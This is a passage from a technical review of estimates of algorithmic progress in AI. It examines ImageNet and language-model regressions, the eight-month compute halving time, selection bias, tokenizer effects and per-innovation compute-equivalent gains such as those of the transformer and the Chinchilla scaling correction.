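The formula also keeps the compute exponent fixed, so it cannot represent innovations whose benefits depend on scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested for a change in the exponent in language models by estimating a separate compute coefficient for each period. The later coefficients were all higher, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Gundlach and colleagues, who also studied language models, argue that steady growth in compute may explain most of what looks like steady progress in algorithms.

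*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares estimates of this kind to the Solow residual, the economic growth left over after counting additional capital and labour. Economists often treat the residual as technological progress, but it includes everything they did not measure. In image classification, it includes the effects of a decade of tuning to one benchmark. For example, the author who replied to Epoch AI's readers noted that training a network to resist deliberately altered images lowers its ImageNet accuracy, yet such networks do better when fine-tuned for more varied tasks. Some ImageNet gains may therefore be useless elsewhere, but the time trend would still count them as algorithmic progress.

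Partly for this reason, the same author advised against forecasting the arrival of general AI from point estimates of around one doubling a year. Forecasters still use the vision estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives it a sixth of the weight in its baseline rate of efficiency progress.

The estimate can also be wrong if developers choose their compute according to how good their algorithms are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, makes this argument about language models but thinks it applies to almost all estimates from published models. If groups with better algorithms also use more compute, a regression attributes some of the gains from algorithms to scale, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If those groups use less compute because they need less, the estimate is too high.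 In Whitfill's simulated data, the true rate of progress was 45% a year, but the estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between scale and the unobserved quality of the algorithms was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much Whitfill assumed that algorithms differ between developers. For the ImageNet models, even the direction of the error is unknown.

Readers of the ImageNet result also disagreed about what it implies for a pause on very large training runs. One argued that algorithmic progress would continue, because researchers find most improvements in small experiments. Another replied that those experiments take compute too, so algorithmic progress would stall if compute stopped growing. Dividing the gains between algorithms and compute cannot settle the disagreement, because it counts only the compute used for each finished model, not the compute used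 to find its design.

### Changing one thing at a time

Compute has risen over time, so the regression depends on networks that used unusually large or small amounts of compute for their year. There are enough of these to estimate the effects of compute and algorithms separately, but not enough to show how the two interact. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that one can substitute for the other.

A controlled experiment gives a reason to doubt Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, in which more compute always raises accuracy. *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) started with a ResNet-200 that scored 79.0% and updated it step by step. Better training methods raised the score to 82.2%, and two small changes to the architecture raised it to 83.4%. One of the steps lengthened training from 90 epochs to 350, which took nearly four times the compute. This lowered accuracy by half a point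 because the network was overfitting (learning its training images too closely). The longer training helped only after later steps added techniques to reduce overfitting.

Bello and colleagues' result also shows that an old training recipe can easily make an old architecture look bad. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) similarly reports that training refinements and small design changes raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.3% to 79.3%, with about 10% more operations per image. That put it ahead of several newer architectures trained in the standard way.

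The same problem affects the comparison between vision transformers and convolutional networks, the older family that includes AlexNet and the ResNets. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) trained both kinds on the same 300 million images and found that vision transformers needed 2 to 4 times less compute for equal performance. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) trained a more modern family of convolutional networks on a larger collection and matched the published results of vision transformers with comparable compute. Vision transformers did save compute relative to the ResNets of 2020, but much of that saving may have been possible with better convolutional networks.

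## The eight-month estimate for language models

In 2024 Ho and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu, applied the pair's earlier method for image classifiers to language models. They again added calendar time to a scaling law, and estimated that the compute needed to pretrain a language model to a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Later work on AI progress often relies on this figure, but its uncertainty is very wide, and one objection, if correct, would remove nearly all of the measured gain.

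### The models and the test texts

Ho and colleagues collected results for about 410 models from 226 papers, including some that they tested themselves. Around 231 models had the perplexity score, publication date, parameter count and training set size that the analysis needed. The scores are for three old benchmarks: Penn Treebank, which consists of newspaper text, and WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, which consist of Wikipedia articles. The two WikiText benchmarks share a test set, but WikiText-103 has a much larger training set and vocabulary.

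The estimate excludes distilled models, compressed models, models that look up text while they run, and models found by automated search, since they probably scale differently. The main analysis also uses at most three models from any paper, because models from the same paper tend to be similar. One paper had supplied 14. A check that dropped this limit and estimated the similarity directly gave a halving time of 4.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 9.9 months.

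### Effective parameters and effective data

The formula treats better algorithms as if they enlarged the model and the dataset. With $t$ as the number of years since a reference date, effective parameters and effective data are

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N t}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D t}$$

These replace $N$ and $D$ in the scaling law:

$$L = \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

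Ho and colleagues dropped the irreducible loss $E$ because they could not estimate it well from their data. They fitted the equation in a form with a separate time coefficient for each term:

$$L = e^{\,a - \alpha_{\text{year}} t - \alpha \ln(N/N_0)} + e^{\,b - \beta_{\text{year}} t - \beta \ln(D/D_0)}$$

$N_0$ and $D_0$ are fixed reference sizes, and $a$ and $b$ differ between benchmarks. The two growth rates are $g_N = \alpha_{\text{year}}/\alpha$ and $g_D = \beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$. Since compute is roughly $6ND$, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, and the halving time is $\ln 2/(g_N + g_D)$ years.

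The fitted values are $\alpha_{\text{year}} = -0.001$, $\alpha = 0.083$, $\beta_{\text{year}} = 0.038$ and $\beta = 0.030$. They give $g_N \approx -0.01$ and $g_D \approx 1.27$, so all of the measured progress is in data efficiency and none in parameter efficiency. Each year, a given amount of text had the same effect as about 3.6 times as much text the year before. These values give a halving time of 6.6 months.

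### The same loss in 2015 and in 2023

Training a 2023 model with 100 million parameters on 1 billion tokens takes $6 \times 10^8 \times 10^9$, or $6 \times 10^{17}$, FLOP. A 2015 model reaches the same loss if each of the two terms in the equation has the same value as for the 2023 model.

For the data term, eight years of progress have to be replaced with more text. The factor is $e^{8 \times 0.038/0.030} = e^{10.1}$, or about 25,000, which means 25 trillion tokens. The parameter term barely changes: the 2015 model needs $e^{8 \times 0.001/0.083}$, or about 1.1, times fewer parameters, which leaves 91 million. The compute needed in 2015 is therefore

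$$6 \times (9.1 \times 10^{7}) \times (2.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is about 23,000 times the 2023 figure and about 50,000 times the compute used to train AlexNet. Nobody in 2015 trained a language model on close to 25 trillion tokens, so there is no real model to check this number against.

The ratio would be the same for any other target loss. The target determines which combination of $N_{\text{eff}}$ and $D_{\text{eff}}$ needs the least compute, and the physical compute for that combination shrinks by a factor of $e^{(g_N+g_D)t}$.

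The ratio is also very sensitive to the coefficients, because $g_D$ is one small number divided by another. Ho and colleagues give the coefficients to three decimal places, so rounding alone could put the true ratio anywhere from about 16,000 to 33,000. A halving time of exactly eight months would give 12 halvings in eight years, and a ratio of only about 4,100.

### Choosing among 90 versions

The equation above is one of about 90 versions that Ho and colleagues tried. They combined 15 structures with six strengths of a penalty that pulls coefficients toward zero. The structures differed in whether progress affected parameters, data or both, in which coefficients varied between benchmarks, and in whether the exponents could change over time.

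Ho and colleagues compared the versions using leave-one-out cross-validation. They removed one language model from the dataset, fitted the equation to the rest, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for every model. The version with the smallest average squared error (0.042) had a different rate of progress for each benchmark. They preferred a version with an error of about 0.048 because it has two fewer coefficients and gives a single rate.

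Without any time trend, the error was at least 0.057, so adding the date improved the predictions. But structures in which only parameters or only data became more efficient predicted about as well as the preferred one, with errors of 0.046 to 0.047. Cross-validation supports the view that something improved over time, but it cannot distinguish better use of parameters from better use of text.

Epoch AI later confirmed that this split is unstable. Small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters. The overall rate was steadier because the two time coefficients tend to offset each other. In 1,000 refits on resampled data, their sum was positive about 95% of the time.

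Ho and colleagues also tried and rejected a simpler formula that used only total compute. The formula gave halving times of one to five months, and it treated a model with a single parameter trained on $10^{24}$ tokens as equal to a model with $10^{12}$ parameters trained on $10^{12}$ tokens.

### Why the interval widened

The March 2024 preprint gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months around the eight-month estimate. The version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year gave a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. A 90% interval is normally narrower than a 95% interval, so the uncertainty grew by more than the two ranges suggest.

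Both intervals come from bootstrapping, or refitting to random resamples, which Erdil and Besiroglu also used for image classifiers. Ho and colleagues bootstrapped the preferred equation alone and several equations combined.

| Halving time in months | Preprint, 95% interval | NeurIPS, 95% interval | NeurIPS, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |
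| Several equations combined | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) |

The interval widened mostly because the abstract now reports a different result. The preprint's 5 to 14 months is for the preferred equation, while the later 2 to 22 months is for the combination. The preprint's combined interval was already 1.5 to 17.6 months.

The other two causes were corrections to the data and a new way of combining equations. Ho and colleagues rechecked the dataset and fixed errors, which lowered the preferred estimate from 8.4 to 6.1 months. They had also been combining the ten best pairs of equation structure and penalty strength, which could include the same structure several times. The new version counts each structure once, with its best penalty, so the interval better reflects how much the estimates vary between structures.

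Over eight years, the two ends of the 90% interval for the combination imply very different gains. With a halving time of 22.5 months, a 2015 model would need 19 times as much compute as a 2023 model with the same loss, and with a halving time of 1.7 months it would need $10^{17}$ times as much. Ho and colleagues were sceptical of the fast end of the interval. Epoch AI's later list of estimates gives the result as 3x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 64x. That range is the 2-to-22-month interval converted to yearly factors, although the list labels it a 95% interval.

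### The 22,000-fold gain and the share credited to scale

If the compute requirement halves every 7.5 months for the nine years from 2014 to 2023, it falls by a factor of $2^{14.4}$, or about 22,000. Ho and colleagues started from 2014 because the earliest model in their dataset with known training compute dates from that year. They estimated that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Effective compute therefore grew about 22-billion-fold, and physical compute accounts for 58% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

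The million-fold figure is imprecise. Ho and colleagues derived it from a doubling time of roughly six months, but doubling exactly every six months for nine years gives only 262,000x. Physical compute's share would then be 56%, which hardly changes the overall conclusion.

The 22,000x gain is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000x. Ho and colleagues think this is unsurprising, because early researchers did not train models with enormous amounts of compute. But a more direct check also showed slower progress. The compute needed to match the transformer Megatron-LM halved every 11.7 months, and for another transformer, ALiBi, it halved every 16.6 months. Over nine years, those rates would give gains of about 600x and 90x. Each trend covers only a handful of models and a few years, so neither is strong evidence against the main estimate.

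Scale gets a larger share of the credit under Shapley values, the method used earlier for ImageNet accuracy. With this method, Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the performance gains to scaling and 5% to 40% to algorithms. The table combines the shares they gave to larger models and larger datasets. Its recurrent networks, including the LSTM, are the older kind of language model that the transformer replaced, and Gopher is a large DeepMind model.

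| Models compared | Scaling | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 57% | 44% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 (2021) | 76% | 24% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 (2021) | 90% | 10% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 87% | 13% |

These shares depend on the fragile split between parameters and data. In the fitted equation, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the parameter term by 17%, but a tenfold increase in effective data reduces the data term by only 7%. The fit assigns all algorithmic progress to the data term, where the same proportional increase has less effect on loss. This probably partly explains why the share attributed to algorithms is smaller here than in the effective-compute calculation. Ho and colleagues describe the shares for individual pairs as illustrative only.

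In a news item from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, Besiroglu attributed the falling share for algorithms in later comparisons to a roughly constant rate of algorithmic progress combined with much faster growth in compute. Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of algorithmic progress had changed by estimating separate halving times before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017. They had too little data to detect smaller changes.

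### Compute and date rise together

As with the image classifiers, compute grew while algorithms improved, so the estimate depends on how much models from the same year vary in size. Ho and colleagues list this among their study's main limitations.

Whitfill argues that developers choose their compute partly according to the quality of their algorithms, so this variation is not random. Whitfill also compared the preprint's fitted data exponent, $\beta$, of about 0.04 with the value of about 0.37 found in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed. The growth rate is $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, so if the experimental value is correct, the preprint overstates the rate of progress about ninefold.

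If the estimate overstated the rate of progress ninefold, the true halving time would be six years instead of eight months, and the nine-year gain would be about 3x (the ninth root of 22,000) instead of 22,000x. This is hard to reconcile with Hernandez and Brown's finding that a transformer matched a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, though that was a different task.

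The experimental exponent also applies only to the reducible part of the loss, while the exponents in Ho and colleagues' main equation apply to the whole loss, because that equation has no irreducible term, $E$. If 1.7 of a loss of 3.0 is irreducible, cutting the rest by 10% lowers the total by only about 4%, so an equation without $E$ will tend to have smaller exponents. Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because adding an irreducible term hardly changed their exponents. But the fit with that term put the irreducible loss on WikiText-103 at zero, which is implausible for real text, so it is weak evidence against the explanation.

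Their preferred explanation is the range of their data. About 80% of the models with known compute used between $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP, and within that range published scaling laws with very different exponents have similar slopes. Whitfill called the ninefold figure a first-pass estimate and noted that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. The figure is best taken as evidence that the estimate depends heavily on a poorly measured exponent.

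Ho and colleagues also undercount the compute of models trained on repeated text. The rule $C \approx 6ND$ needs the number of tokens processed in training, but they used the size of the dataset. A model that passes over its text 100 times uses 100 times as much compute as their formula assigns to it, and some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes. When they counted every token processed, the halving time fell to 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 22.0 months. Many papers do not report the number of passes, and when Ho and colleagues assumed a single pass for those, the estimate fell to 1.7 months and was no longer statistically significant. They argue that counting every repeated token in full is unrealistic because repetition brings diminishing returns. That is a good reason not to treat repeated text as new data, but the repeated passes still use compute.

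### Tokenizers and test texts

Perplexity depends on how the tokenizer splits text into tokens. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 40 per word on a 100-word passage. If another tokenizer splits the same passage into 130 tokens and the model predicts the whole passage equally well, its score improves to a perplexity of $40^{1/1.3}$, or about 17, per token, even though the model itself has not improved.

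Ho and colleagues cite a case in which switching an LSTM from whole words to word pieces, with nothing else changed, reduced perplexity by about 30%. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress reduces perplexity by about 10%, so this one change would look like more than three years of progress. They argue that changes in testing are too small to produce a 10% improvement every year. That is probably right for the whole period, but a single change that many researchers adopted at about the same time could still distort the trend. When Ho and colleagues added a term for vocabulary size, they got a halving time of 5.5 months, close to their main result. Most models tested on the same benchmark used vocabularies of similar size, which would explain the small effect.

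Differences in training text can also affect the estimate. In one reimplementation of a GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size lowered WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. This would look like more efficient use of data in the fitted equation, which does not separate better text from better learning. In addition, roughly one model in eight had trained on the test text. Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 85% of models that had trained on a benchmark's training text but not its test text. The halving time was 5.7 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 12.6 months, so contamination does not appear to drive the result.

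Newer models can also use more of the preceding text when they predict a token. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Whether this is a flaw in the eight-month estimate depends on the definition of algorithmic progress, because many of the methods that made long contexts practical are algorithmic improvements.

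### One gain for every scale

In the worked example, the ratio between 2015 and 2023 did not depend on the target loss. The equation therefore implies the same gain from eight years of research for a tiny model as for the largest model of 2023. Ho and colleagues doubted this, because some older designs are more efficient than the transformer at small scales and some recent methods may help only large models. They warned against concluding that modern methods would let a very small model match a much larger one.

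*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates how a constant time trend can mislead. In its example, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 models than at the scale of 2018 models. If researchers switched to the transformer in 2018 and then only trained larger models, an analysis like Ho and colleagues' would show another tenfold gain by 2025, or about 1.4x a year, even though nobody had improved the algorithms after the switch. According to the post, the eight-month figure is mostly an artifact of the method.

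Versions of the equation with changing exponents could in principle have detected this. Several of them predicted about as well as the preferred version, and Ho and colleagues found that changes in the exponents contributed little. However, their data are poorly suited to testing for such changes because so many of the models fall within a limited range of compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments instead and could account for less than 100x of the 22,000x at small scales.

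### How far relaxed assumptions move the estimate

Anson Ho returned to these problems in the Epoch AI newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress*. In the original equation, software quality depends only on the date, so every developer has equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Ho calls this "clearly false" and accepts that, because of Whitfill's objection, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than estimated, or faster. Whitfill also found a bug in the original code, but fixing it changed the numbers very little. Across the published estimates Ho reviewed, the error bars range from about 1.1x to 300x a year.

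Ho still thinks that progress of "several times per year" is likely, partly because different methods give broadly similar answers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated about 3.5x a year from the length of the tasks that models can complete. It divided the growth rate of task length by the effect of compute on task length to get the growth rate of effective compute, then subtracted the growth rate of physical compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which also avoids perplexity, gave higher but broadly consistent estimates. This agreement eases concerns about the choice of test more than concerns about selection bias, because these estimates also rely on models whose compute the developers chose.

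Ho's own best guess in the article is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. This covers all training, including post-training, so it does not directly revise the eight-month figure. For comparison, the interval corresponds to halving times from a year at the low end to about two months at the high end.

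## Pricing the transformer and other single innovations

A yearly rate of efficiency gain does not show which innovations produced it. Several groups have tried to find out by estimating the compute-equivalent gain from each innovation separately. Gundlach and colleagues got the furthest, accounting for most of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain, but only by extrapolating very small experiments to much larger scales. Nearly all of their total comes from the transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data.

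### From two training runs to two curves

The least compute-intensive way to measure an innovation's gain is to train one network with it and one without it. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, did this with small versions of GPT-2. They trained the plain network for 50,000 steps, then counted the steps a modified network needed to reach the same final loss. Every step took about the same compute, so the ratio of steps is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). With layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, a model with 50 million parameters needed about 27,000 steps, a gain of 1.84x.

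In a model with 110 million parameters, the gain from layer normalization was only 1.42x. A single pair of runs gives the price at one scale, and the price elsewhere may be different. Measuring how it changes takes more runs:

1. Train both versions at several sizes, and tune the learning rate for each version separately.
2. For each version, keep the points with the lowest loss for their compute.
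3. Subtract the irreducible loss and fit a power law, $K C^{-\kappa}$, to what remains.
4. Measure the horizontal gap between the two lines at a chosen loss.

If the lines are parallel, the innovation's gain is the same at every scale. If the new version has a larger $\kappa$, the innovation is scale-dependent, and its gain grows as the new version's compute to the power $\kappa_{\text{new}}/\kappa_{\text{old}} - 1$. The lines can also cross, in which case the new version needs more compute than the old one at small scales and less at large scales.

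Sanderson and colleagues looked for these patterns in seven innovations. They estimated each innovation's gain in compute efficiency from published results and tested five of the seven at two model sizes.

| Innovation | Published results | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20x to 50x | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | 7x to 11x | not tested | not tested |
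| Sparse attention | 4.8x to 7x | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.7x | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Layer normalization | 1.67x | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Multi-query attention | 1x | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| FlashAttention | 1x | 1.06x | 1.00x |

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others. Sparse attention skips some of those comparisons, and multi-query attention stores less information for them. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic but moves less data. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, but its CEG is about 1 because the amount of arithmetic is unchanged.

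Sanderson and colleagues concluded that the gains from sparse and multi-query attention depend on compute, because they rose with model size, and that the gains from layer normalization and rotary encoding do not. The evidence is thin, because the two models differ in size by only about a factor of two and the gains from the supposedly compute-independent innovations fell noticeably between them. The results for the larger model also seem to contain an error. Sparse and multi-query attention both reached a lower loss than the plain network within the 50,000 steps, so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1.

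### Three prices for the transformer

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's contribution without training any models. Their dataset had 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as the LSTM. In the preprint, they refitted their equation with one extra coefficient, which multiplies the predicted loss of every transformer by the same factor. The fitted factor was about 0.954, so a transformer's predicted loss was about 4.6% lower than that of a non-transformer with the same parameter count, amount of data and date.

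Ho and colleagues converted the transformer's lower loss into a CEG by calculating how much smaller its parameter count and dataset could be before it lost its advantage. They estimated a CEG of 7.2x, with a 95% interval of 3.3x to 45.7x. On a logarithmic scale, this is about 20% of the 22,000x gain, or nearly two years of average progress.

A 4.6% cut can be worth so much because loss falls very slowly with compute in this fit. With parameters and data in the best proportion, the fitted exponents (0.079 and 0.029) combine into

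$$\kappa = \frac{0.079 \times 0.029}{0.079 + 0.029} \approx 0.021$$

and the cut is worth $(1/0.954)^{1/0.021}$, or about 9x, which is close to the published median. If the true exponent were twice as large, the same cut would be worth only 3x. The price therefore depends on the same poorly measured exponents as the eight-month halving time.

Published translation results give higher prices. Sanderson and colleagues' range of 20x to 50x comes from the paper that introduced the transformer. Its smaller model took $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP and did at least as well as a rival that took $7.7 \times 10^{19}$, a gain of 23x. The larger model took $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, compared with $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ for a rival of similar quality, a gain of 52x. But the second rival was an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. That is an expensive way to buy a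 little accuracy, so the upper figure probably overstates the gain. Hernandez and Brown's 61x, also for translation, used an older rival from 2014. (Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 60x estimate to Ho and colleagues, whose paper quotes Hernandez and Brown's figure but puts its own estimate at 7.2x.)

The regression may give a lower estimate partly because, like the equation it extends, it barely allows a gain to grow with scale. Its estimate of the transformer's gain rises only from 6.6x at $10^{22}$ FLOP to 7.2x at $10^{25}$ FLOP.

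### The 2022 correction to scaling

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow about equally, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Later work found that the 2020 study erred because it used small models, left the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) out of its parameter count, and started training with a warm-up period of fixed length.

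The Chinchilla scaling law itself can supply a price for the correction. Gundlach and colleagues took it as true:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

They then calculated the loss of a model that divides its compute in the way Kaplan and colleagues recommended:

$$N = 3.6 \times 10^{-6}\, C^{0.73}, \qquad D = 4.6 \times 10^{4}\, C^{0.27}$$

With $10^{22}$ FLOP, the 2020 rule gives a model with 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens, and a loss of about 2.23. The best split is about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens, for a loss of 2.14. A model with the best split would need only $2.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP to reach 2.23, so at this scale the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 3.4.

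As compute increases, the gain first shrinks and then grows. It is about 2.6x at $10^{16}$ FLOP and almost disappears around $10^{19}$, where the two rules recommend nearly the same split. It then rises to 7x at $10^{23}$, and at very large scales it is roughly proportional to the square root of compute.

Ho and colleagues had made a similar calculation and found a gain of 1.75x at the scale of GPT-2 and 4x at the scale of PaLM, a large Google model from 2022. Both figures depend on the assumption that developers would otherwise have followed the 2020 rule. The assumption seems about right, since GPT-3 and PaLM were trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter and Chinchilla's rule calls for about 20.

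*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives two reasons why the correction took until 2022. The mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive training runs.

### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments, which remove or revert one component of a system and measure how much worse the system gets. They started with a small modern transformer and reverted its components one at a time. They also built a "retro" transformer with several components reverted at once, to resemble the 2017 design. They ran these comparisons at about $10^{15}$ FLOP, less compute than EfficientNet needed to match AlexNet.

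| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87x |
| Training with AdamW instead of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67x |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09x |
| Cosine schedule for the learning rate instead of older schedules | under 1.05x |
| AdamW instead of Adam | negligible |

SGD, Adam and AdamW are rules for adjusting a network's parameters during training, and RMSNorm is a simplified form of layer normalization. Gundlach and colleagues also tested rotary position encoding and an activation function called SwiGLU. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that the separate gains between the retro and modern transformers multiply to 3.5x, which implies that rotary encoding and SwiGLU together contribute roughly 1.8x.

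Multiplying the individual gains in a list like this one will overstate the total, though. Switching from the retro to the modern transformer all at once gave a gain of only about 1.3x. Innovations can overlap. If two of them fix the same instability in training, for example, the second has less left to fix. Sanderson and colleagues found much less overlap. In their smaller model, layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave 3.48x, compared with 3.65x from multiplying their separate gains. How much innovations overlap probably depends on which ones are combined.

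Replacing an LSTM with the retro transformer gave a further 4.7x, so the whole step from the LSTM to the modern transformer was worth 6.3x. For innovations that are hard to test in tiny models, Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other papers: 2x for mixture of experts, about 3x for better datasets and about 1.6x for better tokenizers. The total is then

$$6.28 \times 2 \times 3 \times 1.6 \approx 60$$

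which is more than 350 times too small to explain 22,000x.

Even some of this 60x is doubtful. The tokenizer estimate relies on a paper in which inefficient tokenization raised training costs by 68%. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, that figure seems to come from applying a tokenizer trained only on English to multilingual text, which few developers would do.

### A gain that grows with compute

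Because of the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether innovations improve compute efficiency more in larger models. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11 million on web text, tuning the learning rate equally for each design. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best points above $10^{16}$ FLOP.

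The lines for the modern and retro transformers were nearly parallel, and so were those for transformers trained with AdamW and with SGD. The compute savings from these innovations therefore change little with scale, at least over the range tested. The LSTM's line was clearly less steep than the transformer's, and the transformer's gain over the LSTM grew from about 6x at $10^{15}$ FLOP to 28x at $10^{17}$.

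These two points give a rough rule. A hundredfold increase in compute multiplied the gain by $28/6$, or about 4.7, so the gain grows as compute to the power

$$\frac{\log_{10}(28/6)}{2} \approx 0.33$$

Doubling the compute then raises the gain by about 26%. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the gain to 91x at the compute of leading models in 2017. By the rough rule, the gain reaches 91x near $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, about as much as the smaller of the first two transformers used.

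The paper's November 2026 revision puts the transformer's gain at 7.9x, 29x and about 77x for the same three scales. Its fitted exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the gain grows as the transformer's compute to the power $0.093/0.067 - 1$, or 0.39. Measured against the LSTM's compute, which is larger at any given loss, the power is $1 - 0.067/0.093$, or 0.28. The rough figure of 0.33 lies between the two.

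### How the total reaches 6,930x

Gundlach and colleagues assigned each year the typical training compute of that year's notable models, so that they could compare the efficiency gains they estimated for single innovations with a rate of improvement over time. Typical training compute grew by about 4.2x a year and was $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP in 2023.

| Source of gain over the LSTM | 2023 | 2025 |
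|---|---|---|
| Transformer, scaled by the 2020 rule | 725x | 846x |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7x | nearly 10x |
| Innovations with a constant gain | 2.6x | 2.6x |
| Total | 6,930x | 21,400x |

The 2.6x in the last category is the product of a 2x gain from mixture of experts and a 1.3x gain from replacing the retro transformer with the modern one. The total excludes better data and tokenizers, which Gundlach and colleagues suggest may explain part of the remaining threefold gap between it and Ho and colleagues' 22,000x.

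On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent innovations make up 89% of the 2023 total. The total tripled between 2023 and 2025 entirely because the same innovations were applied to larger training runs.

The ICML 2026 abstract still gives 6,930x, but the November 2026 revision lowers the total to 3,360x, mainly because the transformer's contribution falls from 725x to 352x. On a logarithmic scale, 3,360x is still about 80% of the 22,000x. In the revision's sensitivity analysis, the total ranges from 485x to 35,860x.

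The agreement with 22,000x is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho and colleagues' interval is so wide that many totals would have agreed with it. The total also depends on which models are used to set the compute for 2023. Ho and colleagues put the largest training runs of the time at about $10^{25}$ FLOP, nearly 800 times the figure that Gundlach and colleagues used. At $10^{25}$ FLOP, the growth implied by the table would make the original total around 90,000x.

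### Five orders of magnitude

The largest of these experiments used roughly $10^{17}$ FLOP, while the total for 2023 is calculated for $1.3 \times 10^{22}$. The extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, from measurements that cover about two. If the LSTM's true exponent were 0.077 instead of 0.067, the gain would grow as compute to the power 0.21 instead of 0.39, and at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP it would be about eight times smaller than extrapolated. Nobody has trained an old-fashioned LSTM near that scale, so the extrapolation can't be checked directly.

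The exponents could easily be off by that much, because they depend on a design's settings as well as the design itself. Gundlach and colleagues found that turning off dropout, which randomly silences parts of a network to prevent overfitting, reduced the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Similarly, researchers long thought SGD was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until a 2025 study found only a small difference with the right settings. The transformer's exponent is more certain, because a separate study with the same tokenizer and similar data found values of 0.092 to 0.106.

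The experiments may also understate the transformer's advantage, because they used passages of only 128 tokens. Ho and colleagues note that the advantage may be larger with more than 1,000 tokens of context.

The transformer's measured gain also depends on the type of recurrent network it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain LSTM and left out variants from after 2018. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared one of those variants, the xLSTM, with transformers built like Meta's Llama 2. Across 672 training runs, ranging from $2.8 \times 10^{18}$ to $8.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget, so the transformer's gain over this baseline is a factor of less than 1.

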